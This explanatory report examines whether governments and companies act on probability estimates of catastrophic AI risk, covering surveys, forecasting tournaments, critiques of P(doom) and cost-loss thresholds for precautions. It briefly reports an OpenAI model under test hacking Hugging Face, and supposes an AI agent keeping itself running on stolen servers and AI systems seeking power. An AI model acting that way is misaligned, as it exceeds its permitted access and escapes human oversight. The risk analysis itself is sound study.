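# Do decision-makers act on probability estimates of catastrophic AI risk?

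## What it means to act on a probability of AI catastrophe

Some people who build advanced artificial intelligence, and some who study it, estimate the chance that it will cause a catastrophe. Their estimates range from near zero to near certainty. Whether governments and companies act on these estimates, and whether they should, are separate questions from whether the estimates are right. Both questions require some definitions before anyone can answer them.

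Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the study of whether AI systems keep to human intentions, at the AI company Anthropic. On 9 September 2026 he wrote on X of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). His colleague Jacob Coxon had resigned the day before, accusing Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Within days members of Congress from both parties had called for new rules, according to The Indian Express. President Trump had not called for any. *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (Mason, 2026) reports that when asked whether he had any concerns about the risk, he said, "No, I don't have any," and added that he worried about losing the AI race to China.

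Hubinger's 10% estimate is for "within the next decade", which runs to September 2036. The summary at the head of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* wrongly gives the period as "this decade", although the article below has it right. The mistake may have come from Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade". The difference matters because a 10% chance spread evenly over ten years comes to only about 4% over the first four. Hubinger afterwards said that the risk from today's models is low, so most of his 10% probably falls in the later years. The estimate is his own, not Anthropic's, as Financial Express points out in *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

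### The terms

A probability estimate is a number for how likely an event is, whether it comes from data, a model or expert judgement. Estimates for an AI catastrophe rest mostly on judgement, since there are no past cases to count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines probability in this sense as, roughly, the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence now available. On this view, a probability describes what someone is entitled to believe, so two careful people with different evidence can give different estimates without either having made a mistake.

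Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that a large survey of AI researchers used nearly that wording, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and got answers from 0% to 100%. Hubinger's post covers only extinction, so any estimate he gave for existential risk over the same ten years would have to be at least as high.

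Catastrophic risk, the looser term, is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death, from which the world might still recover. Definitions differ on how large the harm must be. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), sets the threshold at about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law also requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but gives no probability for either word (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, as archived by AGORA). A person could therefore, without contradiction, expect a catastrophe in California's sense within a few years and think one in Grey and Segerie's sense remote.

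Present harm is damage that AI already does to identifiable people, such as through fraud or sexual deepfakes. Grey and Segerie cite a public database of more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, including car crashes and biased lending decisions. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), contrasts SB 53's concerns with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns", and much of the political argument follows the same division.

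P(doom) is the informal name for a person's own probability of an existentially bad outcome from AI. These figures are mostly not comparable, though people treat them as if they were. Grey and Segerie note that many people name no time span, that "doom" can mean extinction or something short of it, and that each figure rests on assumptions about how fast AI will advance and how institutions will respond. For example, their own list follows a sentence about extinction risk and includes 10–25% for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But in the interview that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, Amodei gave this as his chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". He was counting misuse by people and states as well as failures of the AI itself, and he did not say that everyone would die.

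Even one person can give different figures on different occasions. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the field, said that if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. In April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential threat was "more than 50%". The essay *The Problem*, which argues that superintelligent AI is an extreme danger, quotes both. The figures do not directly contradict each other, since the second has no time span and may cover more than extinction, but an official would want to know which one to use.

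How an event is defined can change its probability more than any disagreement about the facts. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a harm can be improbable in any one interaction with an AI system but probable over a year of use by a whole population. As a hypothetical example, if each conversation has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, at least one case of harm is nearly certain over ten million conversations.

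A probability also differs from the confidence that someone places in it. An estimate of 10% can rest on a century of accident records or an afternoon's reflection. The *Analytic Standards* (2015) of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) require American intelligence analysts to state the likelihood of an event and, in a separate sentence, their confidence in the basis for that judgement, which depends on the quantity and quality of the evidence and on the reasoning. (The same document uses "very unlikely" for probabilities between 5% and 20%, though most people did not read Hubinger's post that way.) Agencies have found the rule on confidence hard to follow. NIU, the intelligence community's own university, attributes this to an earlier version that did not define the confidence levels, so analysts interpreted them differently.

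Bostrom argues that a probability estimate should include doubt about the analysis behind it. Suppose a study puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the study contains a serious error, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of the disaster if it does. The possibility of error alone contributes one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the study's own figure. Correcting a very small estimate in this way nearly always raises it. Correcting an estimate of 10% can raise or lower it, because the error may be in the argument for danger. The possibility that the experts are wrong is therefore not, by itself, a reason to move Hubinger's figure in one direction.

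### From a number to an action

Between an estimate and anything done about it lie five steps, and the chain can break at each.

1. Someone makes the estimate. It is useless if the event, the time span or the grounds are too vague for anybody else to work with.
2. The people who must decide believe it. They may take it for exaggeration or salesmanship, or agree with it aloud and change none of their plans.
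3. They compare it with an action threshold, meaning the probability above which a given measure is worth its cost to whoever decides. If nobody has worked one out, 1% and 10% both count as "a risk" and lead to the same result.
4. Someone with authority and a motive takes it up. Often the alarmed have no power to stop anything, and those who have the power gain by carrying on.
5. That actor coordinates with others whose conduct could undo the measure. Each may be willing to slow down if the rest do, and none willing to go first.

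Coxon's criticism of his two former employers describes a failure of belief at OpenAI and a failure of coordination at Anthropic. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". At Anthropic, by his account, people understood the stakes well but raced on because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. This is one departing employee's view, but it fits with Mason's report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that week that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work and hoped others would do the same.

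Grey and Segerie describe the fourth and fifth failures in general terms. A company may know of a danger and accept it to protect its market position. Each company or country gains when others spend on safety but would rather not pay for it itself, and even one that intends to hold back cannot credibly promise to do so without enforcement. None of these obstacles depends on whether the probability estimate is correct.

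Trump's response stopped at the second step, and the question of a threshold never came up because he said the catastrophe would not happen. On 13 September he said that "very negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" (The Straits Times, *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI*, 2026). The next day he called the whole thing a hoax (Financial Express, *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’*, 2026).

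### What counts as acting on an estimate

A decision-maker acts on a probability estimate if a different estimate would have led to a different action. Suppose a minister reads an estimate of ">10%" and funds a laboratory to test AI models. If she would also have funded it after reading 0.01%, because the money was already in the budget or because a neighbouring country has such a laboratory, she did not act on the estimate, even if she cites it in speeches.

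Formal models show explicitly how decisions can depend on the probability of catastrophe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) analyzes when two rival states would keep to an agreement on AI instead of racing. Their choice depends on how much each values winning, how likely a state that breaks the agreement is to win, and P(doom), defined here as the probability of catastrophe without coordination. The paper's example assumes a P(doom) of at least 0.1 and a value for winning of at most 1.5 on its scale. If P(doom) is 0.05, the agreement is stable only if a state that defects has less than a 70% chance of winning. If the value of winning is higher, a P(doom) of 0.33 or more can offset it. States that reasoned this way would be acting on an estimate in the strict sense, since a different number could change what they did.

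Nobody can observe how actors would have responded in September 2026 if Hubinger's post had given a different figure, so evidence that an estimate influenced real actors has to be indirect. The best evidence would be an actor publishing a threshold in advance, then taking the promised action once the estimate passed it. Decent evidence would be a change of course after an estimate is revised, when little else has changed, or a record of deliberations in which someone weighs the probability against the downsides of a measure. If an actor mentions the number after the decision, that is very weak evidence.

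Some measures are worth taking across a wide range of probabilities, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends looking for these when no precise estimate is available. An actor who would do the same at 2% as at 20% can still pass the test if there is some lower probability at which they would stop, and for a cheap measure that probability may be very low. Bostrom's case for action is harder to judge by this test. He estimates that the future could hold at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives, so cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Anyone who relies on that calculation would work on the problem as readily at 0.001% as at 10%, and Hubinger's figure would make little difference to them.

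Signing a public statement about AI risk is evidence of belief, the second step, rather than of a response to the estimates. In 2023 hundreds of AI experts signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2026 more than 1,300 staff at AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace the technology, as CBS News reported. Signers gave up little, and both texts ask mainly for others to act. Coxon gave up his job, which is stronger evidence, but his resignation does not show at what probability he would have stayed.

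Legislators can also act on an incident without having a numerical estimate in mind. In July 2026, two months before Hubinger's post, House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI model under test had hacked another company, Hugging Face. The bill would give Congress the authority to switch off AI models that threaten the public. The hack may well have raised some members' estimates of the chance of something worse, and to that extent they also acted on a probability.

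An actor may also be responding to some other risk. Trump said he feared that the United States would be "in a very bad position" if it failed to win, and he put the American lead over China at about a year. He might well change his policy if he learned that the lead had shrunk to a month, but presumably not if Hubinger raised his estimate from 10% to 20%.

### Two readings of inaction

If most decision-makers fail the test, one reading is that they neglect a risk they should heed. Bostrom argues that a risk is not negligible just because it is hard to quantify. If you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in a cave, he says, the cave is unsafe for the purpose of deciding whether to go in, even if you have no statistics on lions. Grey and Segerie add that an existential catastrophe leaves no chance to learn from the mistake, which rules out the usual method of waiting for an accident and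 then writing the rules. Some of the people giving high probabilities also work inside AI companies, where they can see the technology and have money to lose by frightening the public.

Officials may instead be right not to act on weak numbers. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of claims. The most direct argument it records for this view, made by only two speakers, is that a valid probability requires prior occurrences and known mechanisms, and that AI doom has neither, so any number for it is mere speculation. Others held that different catastrophes deserve attention first, that fear of doom distracts from concrete harms, or that if the danger is centuries away, later generations will be better placed to deal with it. The Los Angeles Times reports that optimists note most predicted disasters, including the Y2K computer bug, never came because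 people fixed the problems as they arose. It also reports that cynics suspect the big AI companies of talking up the danger to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. If the cynics are right, a company's warnings are poor evidence of danger, even when the individual researcher is sincere.

The two sides disagree about what to do when there is no track record. Requiring prior occurrences is too strict a rule if taken literally, because it would rule out giving a probability for anything that has never happened, and governments prepare for many such events. Setting the number aside is also a choice, since a government that does nothing acts as if the probability were below its threshold. But the sceptics have a stronger case about particular measures. A figure that could as well be 1% as 20% may be enough to justify paying for tests and inspections, but not halting an industry.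 The sceptics' position also implies that officials who hold back only because the numbers are weak should spend money to get better ones, and act when they have them.

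## Where the estimates come from and whether they can carry a decision

Hubinger's ">10%" is one researcher's judgement. Several groups have asked other people for estimates since 2016, but few of those people answered the same question as Hubinger, which was about extinction alone and within ten years. If we ignore the differences between the questions, 10% is near the middle of AI researchers' answers, well below the answers of leaders in AI safety, and far above the answers that forecasters with good records on other subjects gave in 2022.

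### The main surveys and forecasts

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 wave, which collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 answered a question that begins "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing" and ends with the words on extinction or disempowerment quoted earlier. The question gives no date. AI Impacts ran the next wave in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. A Czech news article, Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives the number of answers as 1,489.

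The most elaborate exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, is older. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", who have unusually good records on short-term political and economic questions. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes four stages in which participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked until then, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the others would forecast and the closest scored best. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

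A Delphi study polls experts anonymously in rounds and shows them each other's ratings and reasons before they answer again. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran one from September to November 2025 with 272 specialists from 37 countries. For each of 24 AI risks they claimed to know about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Assuming no new measures against AI risk, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

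In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety gave probability estimates ahead of a meeting on existential risk. In November 2026, Julian Kauk, a researcher at the University of Jena, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question word for word and published their answers in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

| Who answered | Outcome and period | Median | Mean |
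|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| AI experts, 2022 | Same | 3% | – |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% | 18% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
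| Delphi panel, late 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, by 2030 | – | 21.5% |
| Language models, November 2026 | Same question as AI researchers in 2023 | 10.0% | 10.2% |

### What moves the headline figure

In 2023, surveyed AI researchers gave a median risk estimate of 5% and a mean of 16%. The mean is so much higher because most answers were near zero while a minority were very large, with the middle 90% ranging from 0% to 70%. Survey reports tend to lead with the median because a few careless answers of 90% cannot shift it. But there is a good case for using the mean to make decisions. An official who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use it, by the ordinary rules of probability, because a one-in-ten chance that the true risk is 70% adds seven points by itself. This reasoning holds only if the people who gave extreme answers thought about them.

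Who replies matters at least as much. Smartmania reports that about a tenth of the people contacted for the December 2024 wave responded. Half of those who answered the question gave 10% or more, so at most about one in twenty of the researchers contacted are known to have given an estimate that high. Those who didn't respond might agree, or might have ignored the survey because they thought the subject silly. Katja Grace, who has led all four waves, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the survey's method because they misunderstand it.

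Selection bias is more obvious in the February 2026 group. People who attend a meeting on existential risk have mostly already decided that the risk deserves their time, so a median of 25% is unsurprising. The Delphi panel included people who volunteered, and its members rated only the risks in their own specialities. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that both factors could raise the figures.

In the tournament, the AI experts who ranked in the top fifth at predicting other people's forecasts gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for all the AI experts, but there were only five people in that top fifth. Superforecasters did better than experts at this task, mainly because they were better at predicting one another. Hadshar suggests that they may have had this advantage because they are a small social group who have talked about forecasts for years.

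Estimates also vary widely with the period they cover. The tournament's AI experts put extinction from AI at 0.02% by 2030 and at 3% by 2100, 150 times as high. Some personal estimates give no period, and others depend on a condition. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% with no time span, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because the terms differ, it isn't clear which of the two is more worried.

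Forecasters give higher probabilities when the question sets a lower threshold for harm. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly panel, LEAP, whose members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and high-performing forecasters, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. In 2022 superforecasters had given a 0.73% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Four years of AI progress may explain part of that hundredfold gap, but the different definition of harm surely explains most of it.

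The Delphi study's threshold for catastrophe is also lower than the tournament's, at a million deaths compared with some 800 million, and financial losses alone can meet it. An expert could therefore have contributed to the panel's 12.8% for catastrophe from false information while thinking only of financial losses. The estimates for the 18 risks also can't be combined into an overall probability. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the joint probability and warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

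How a survey asks for a probability can greatly change the answer. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, quotes an experiment from the tournament's report. A sample of 912 college graduates, answering in percentages, gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. A follow-up survey first gave examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked people to complete the phrase "1-in-X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Answering in percentages may lead people to choose numbers above 1%, or the examples of rare events may lead them to choose tiny probabilities. Either way, at least one of the medians is very wrong. The wording may affect AI specialists less than the public, but AI Impacts also asks for a bare probability, and in the Delphi study an expert who had no idea and spread the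 points evenly would have given catastrophe 20%.

Professionals can also misdescribe their own question. LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would say, by 2030, that the world most closely matched a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report first presented this figure as the probability of the scenario, and the institute corrected it after titotal and other critics objected.

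Most estimates already include a guess about what governments will do. Some tournament teams gave successful regulation as a reason for expecting low risk. A minister who took their low estimate as grounds for not regulating would remove one of the reasons it was low. A reader of Hanania made the same objection in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. To decide on a measure, a government needs estimates of the risk with and without it. The Delphi study comes closest to providing these. It covers dangerous capabilities, meaning AI abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm. The estimated chance of catastrophe from these was 21.5% under business as usual and 12% if governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". However, the study didn't define those efforts, so each expert imagined their own.

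The language models' 10% is probably the weakest of the estimates, even though the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. Estimates rose from 7% for the cheapest models to 13% for the most expensive, which might reflect some insight into their own abilities or their training data. An official who asks a few chatbots for a second opinion will mostly get a repeat of the published surveys, without the disagreement in them.

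### The argument that these numbers cannot guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should disregard such figures altogether. Unlike a private bettor, they say, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, especially if the restrictions burden some more than others. They consider three ways a forecaster might provide that justification and argue that all three fail for extinction from AI.

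One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's accidents from those of similar drivers, who form a "reference class". Choosing the class is always partly a judgement, but for car insurance the choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. For AI, the candidates include the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, and neither shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

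Forecasters can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened if they have a tested theory of how it would occur. No one has seen an asteroid end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, know how much rarer larger ones are, and can estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Forecasters have no comparable theory or data for AI, where the unknowns are technological progress and human institutions.

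People have still tried to build the estimate from smaller pieces. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose figures Hadshar lists, gave a 65% chance that powerful planning systems would be feasible by 2070 and an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to deploy them. He put the chance that safe ones would be much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones at 40%, and the chance that some would then seek power in highly damaging ways at 65%. The product is about 14%. Readers can easily see which numbers they disagree with, but small disagreements compound. Raising each number by ten points gives 25%, and lowering each by ten gives 6%.

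That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point out that after the tournament's participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the chart. A good record on other questions doesn't make up for being unable to explain a judgement, because skill at forecasting one kind of event need not carry over to another. A superb forecaster of elections who announced that aliens would land within a year would convince nobody.

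They also argue mathematically that a habit of exaggerating tiny risks would never show in anyone's forecasting record. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Their forecasts differ on only about one question in a hundred, and only slightly. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead, you would need roughly a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another standard measure.

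Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens is also unlimited, so it is prudent for forecasters to report the upper end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons for underestimating the risk because they think those who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. Those reasons include two that titotal mentions, the habit of expecting the future to resemble the present and the wish to avoid distressing information.

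Much of this is right, but the scoring argument applies to a dispute between 1% and one in a million, not to one between 1% and 10%. Records can help settle the latter. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of a hundred unrelated events, and sees only one happen, has been overestimating their probability. The alien example is harder to answer. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, where she says that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim.

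### What the sceptics' critics reply

One reply is that people who refuse to give a number still act on one, as Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay illustrates. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called 15% an optimist's figure. Narayanan and Kapoor say that is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic, which implies a figure of around 0.015%. They also say that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" existential risk. This is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, and it also lacks a reference class or tested theory.

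A reader made a similar point in a comment on the essay, arguing that if nobody can know the risk, nobody can know that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies should not also have to be helpful if the risk is high.

They would presumably appeal to the burden of proof, which seems to be the main point of disagreement. Who bears that burden is a political question that better forecasting wouldn't settle. If letting companies build what they like is the neutral starting point, those who want to stop them must justify their risk estimates. But if building a technology that might kill everyone also imposes something on people who could reasonably object, the companies owe a justification too, and "the risk is too uncertain to estimate" is a poor justification.

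Forecasters can also test themselves on nearer events. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that predicting AI milestones is useful, but warn that the milestones are often poorly defined. On the forecasting website Metaculus, more than 1,300 people put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. But the question defines parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, so reaching it would be little evidence of danger.

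A better indicator would be an event much more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one. Suppose there is a 60% chance that next year an AI agent will keep itself running on stolen servers for a month if AI is on course for catastrophe, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Someone who starts with a 5% estimate of catastrophe should move to about 14% if this happens and to under 3% if it doesn't. The 60% and 20% are judgements too. But two people who disagree about extinction can write down their own figures for both cases in advance, and a year later one of them will have to revise their risk estimate more than the other.

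### Separating evidence from ignorance

Lohn (2026) accepts much of the sceptics' complaint and proposes a different kind of number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, he argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. He gives the example of a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so what Lohn calls the Belief in a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between the two represents ignorance. Someone who had to give one probability might say 1/3, based on the visible sides, but that figure would not show that half the die was hidden.

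For AI, an expert would divide 100% among confidence that catastrophe will happen, confidence that it won't, and not knowing. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe, and asks what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%.

Suppose they mean that they don't know. Then the pair offers no evidence of catastrophe only if both are ignorant, which has a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. Their combined Belief in catastrophe is the remaining 0.32, which is higher than either had alone because two separate pieces of evidence support it. Plausibility is 1 because neither has any evidence against catastrophe.

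Now suppose they mean that they are 85% and 80% sure there will be no catastrophe. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. They contradict each other in the remaining 0.29. Yager's rule counts this contradiction as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03 / 0.71, or about 0.042.

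The same two experts' estimates of 15% and 20% can therefore support anything from 4% to a Belief of 32% with nothing ruled out, which is a strong reason to ask what the experts meant. Lohn would have officials ask, in addition to the usual question, how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers might show that some disputes aren't about what people thought. He shows that a group at 0.1% and a group at 25% could have the same Belief in catastrophe and differ only over how much evidence there is against it.

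The method has gaps as a guide to action, and Lohn concedes several. The rules for combining experts' estimates give different and sometimes paradoxical answers. Both rules above also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but most people who estimate AI risk have read the same papers. For that case Lohn uses a third method, closer to averaging. Experts have less practice at giving Beliefs than probabilities, and they would still be quantifying something nobody can measure. The brief also has no rule for whether an official should act on Belief or Plausibility. If Belief is 3%, Plausibility is 32%, and a measure is worth taking once the risk reaches 10%, the official knows more than before but still has to decide which figure to act on.

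### Which decisions the numbers can support

How accurate an estimate must be depends on its use. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish three uses. Weighing the costs and benefits of a measure requires an accurate probability. Setting priorities requires only a ranking of risks by likelihood. Getting different groups to work together may require only an upper or lower bound that all of them accept. Like Bostrom, they do not think that uncertainty makes a risk negligible. One estimate puts the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war between America and Russia between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence. Rowe and Beard think that such a high upper bound is itself a reason to give the risk more attention.

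Existing AI estimates can support a rough ranking, but they are too imprecise to order risks with similar scores. The four most severe risks in the Delphi study score between 3.47 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. Whether AI ranks above nuclear weapons depends on the outcome. The tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear weapons more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

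Money for research is easier to justify, and the tournament provides some direct evidence. Participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of extinction from AI differed about eightfold. One explanation is that they thought AI safety was underfunded at the time. When asked how to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing efforts, superforecasters ultimately put nuclear risk first. So the two groups agreed on where to spend a little more, even though they could not resolve their disagreement about the size of the risk. Research can also provide information missing from the surveys, such as which safeguards work and what they cost, which Saeri and colleagues did not ask.

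A similar point applies to precautions that a government can reverse, such as outside testing before release, compulsory incident reporting, and a rehearsed plan for pausing a model. If the risk turns out to be 0.1%, the government has wasted some money and can repeal the rule, while if it turns out to be 20%, the government has a system to build on. A commenter on Hanania's essay argued that 2% and 17% call for much the same response, which seems right for measures like these.

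It is much less clear that the estimates can support a long halt to frontier AI development, which would be costly and hard to undo. The median superforecaster in the tournament gave 0.38% for extinction by 2100, and the median safety leader in February 2026 gave 25% for extinction or disempowerment over the same period. Anyone whose threshold for a halt falls between those figures could justify halting or not halting by choosing whom to ask. Pollsters can instead ask researchers what should be done, without asking for a probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A government can learn from this that many people close to the technology would accept the losses, or at least say they would. But AI researchers have no special knowledge of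 what a halt would do to the economy, or of whether China would join it.

The same weakness applies to arguments for doing less. An official who cites the superforecasters' 0.38% as a reason to cancel safety testing is relying on a judgement from 2022. In the tournament's follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a figure about four times as high when told to assume that AI able to substitute fully for human labour would arrive by 2070.

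## How high a probability must be before action pays

Under a simple rule used by weather forecasters, a precaution is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. Each measure therefore has its own threshold, which is very low for cheap measures against AI risk. The rule needs several corrections before it can be applied to expensive ones.

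### The rule from weather forecasting

The idea of a probability threshold for action goes back to a 1922 paper on weather warnings by the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström. For example, a fruit grower can protect an orchard from frost at a cost C, or leave it unprotected and lose L if frost strikes. The average loss without protection is p × L, where p is the chance of frost. Protection is therefore worth paying for when pL is more than C, which means when p is more than C/L. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which is worth taking when the forecast probability is above 10%. The loss can include human suffering, provided that someone can put a number on it.

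Real thresholds are often lower than that. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* cites estimates of 2–5% for protecting orchards from frost, 3% for raisin drying, 1–12% for loading fuel onto aircraft and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. An orchard owner who pays for protection whenever the chance of frost is 5% can expect the money to be wasted nineteen times out of twenty.

Most precautions remove only part of a risk. If a measure removes a share r of it, the expected benefit is r × p × L, and the measure pays when

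p > C / (rL).

Effectiveness therefore matters as much as probability. A measure that removes half of a risk is worth taking at one-fifth of the probability needed to justify an equally expensive measure that removes a tenth of it.

The rule suits weather partly because forecasters can check their probabilities. If rain follows only 6% of their 10% forecasts, they can relabel those forecasts as 6%. Nobody can check probabilities of human extinction this way, so the rule can give a threshold for AI, but there is no reliable p to compare with it. The grower also faces the same choice night after night and can think in averages, while extinction would happen once. This second difference is less serious, because Richardson shows that the rule still works if users replace money with utility, a number for how much each outcome matters to them. Those who especially dread the large loss then act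 at probabilities below C/L.

### A worked example

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. The figure comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, or the extra wages they will accept for small increases. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

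At $10 million per life, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion. Suppose the government could remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI for $330 billion, or $1,000 per person. Then rL is a tenth of $3.3 quadrillion, or $330 trillion, and the measure pays if the risk is above 0.1%. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is over a hundred times that threshold. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is nearly four times the threshold, though it covers the whole period to 2100. If the measure removed only a thousandth of the risk, the threshold would rise to 10%, and even Hubinger's estimate would barely exceed it.

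The method can imply that the government should be willing to pay more than anyone could pay. At p = 10%, removing a tenth of the risk would be worth $33 trillion. That is about 14 months of American output at $85,000 a head, the figure that the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Removing the whole risk would be worth nearly 12 years of output.

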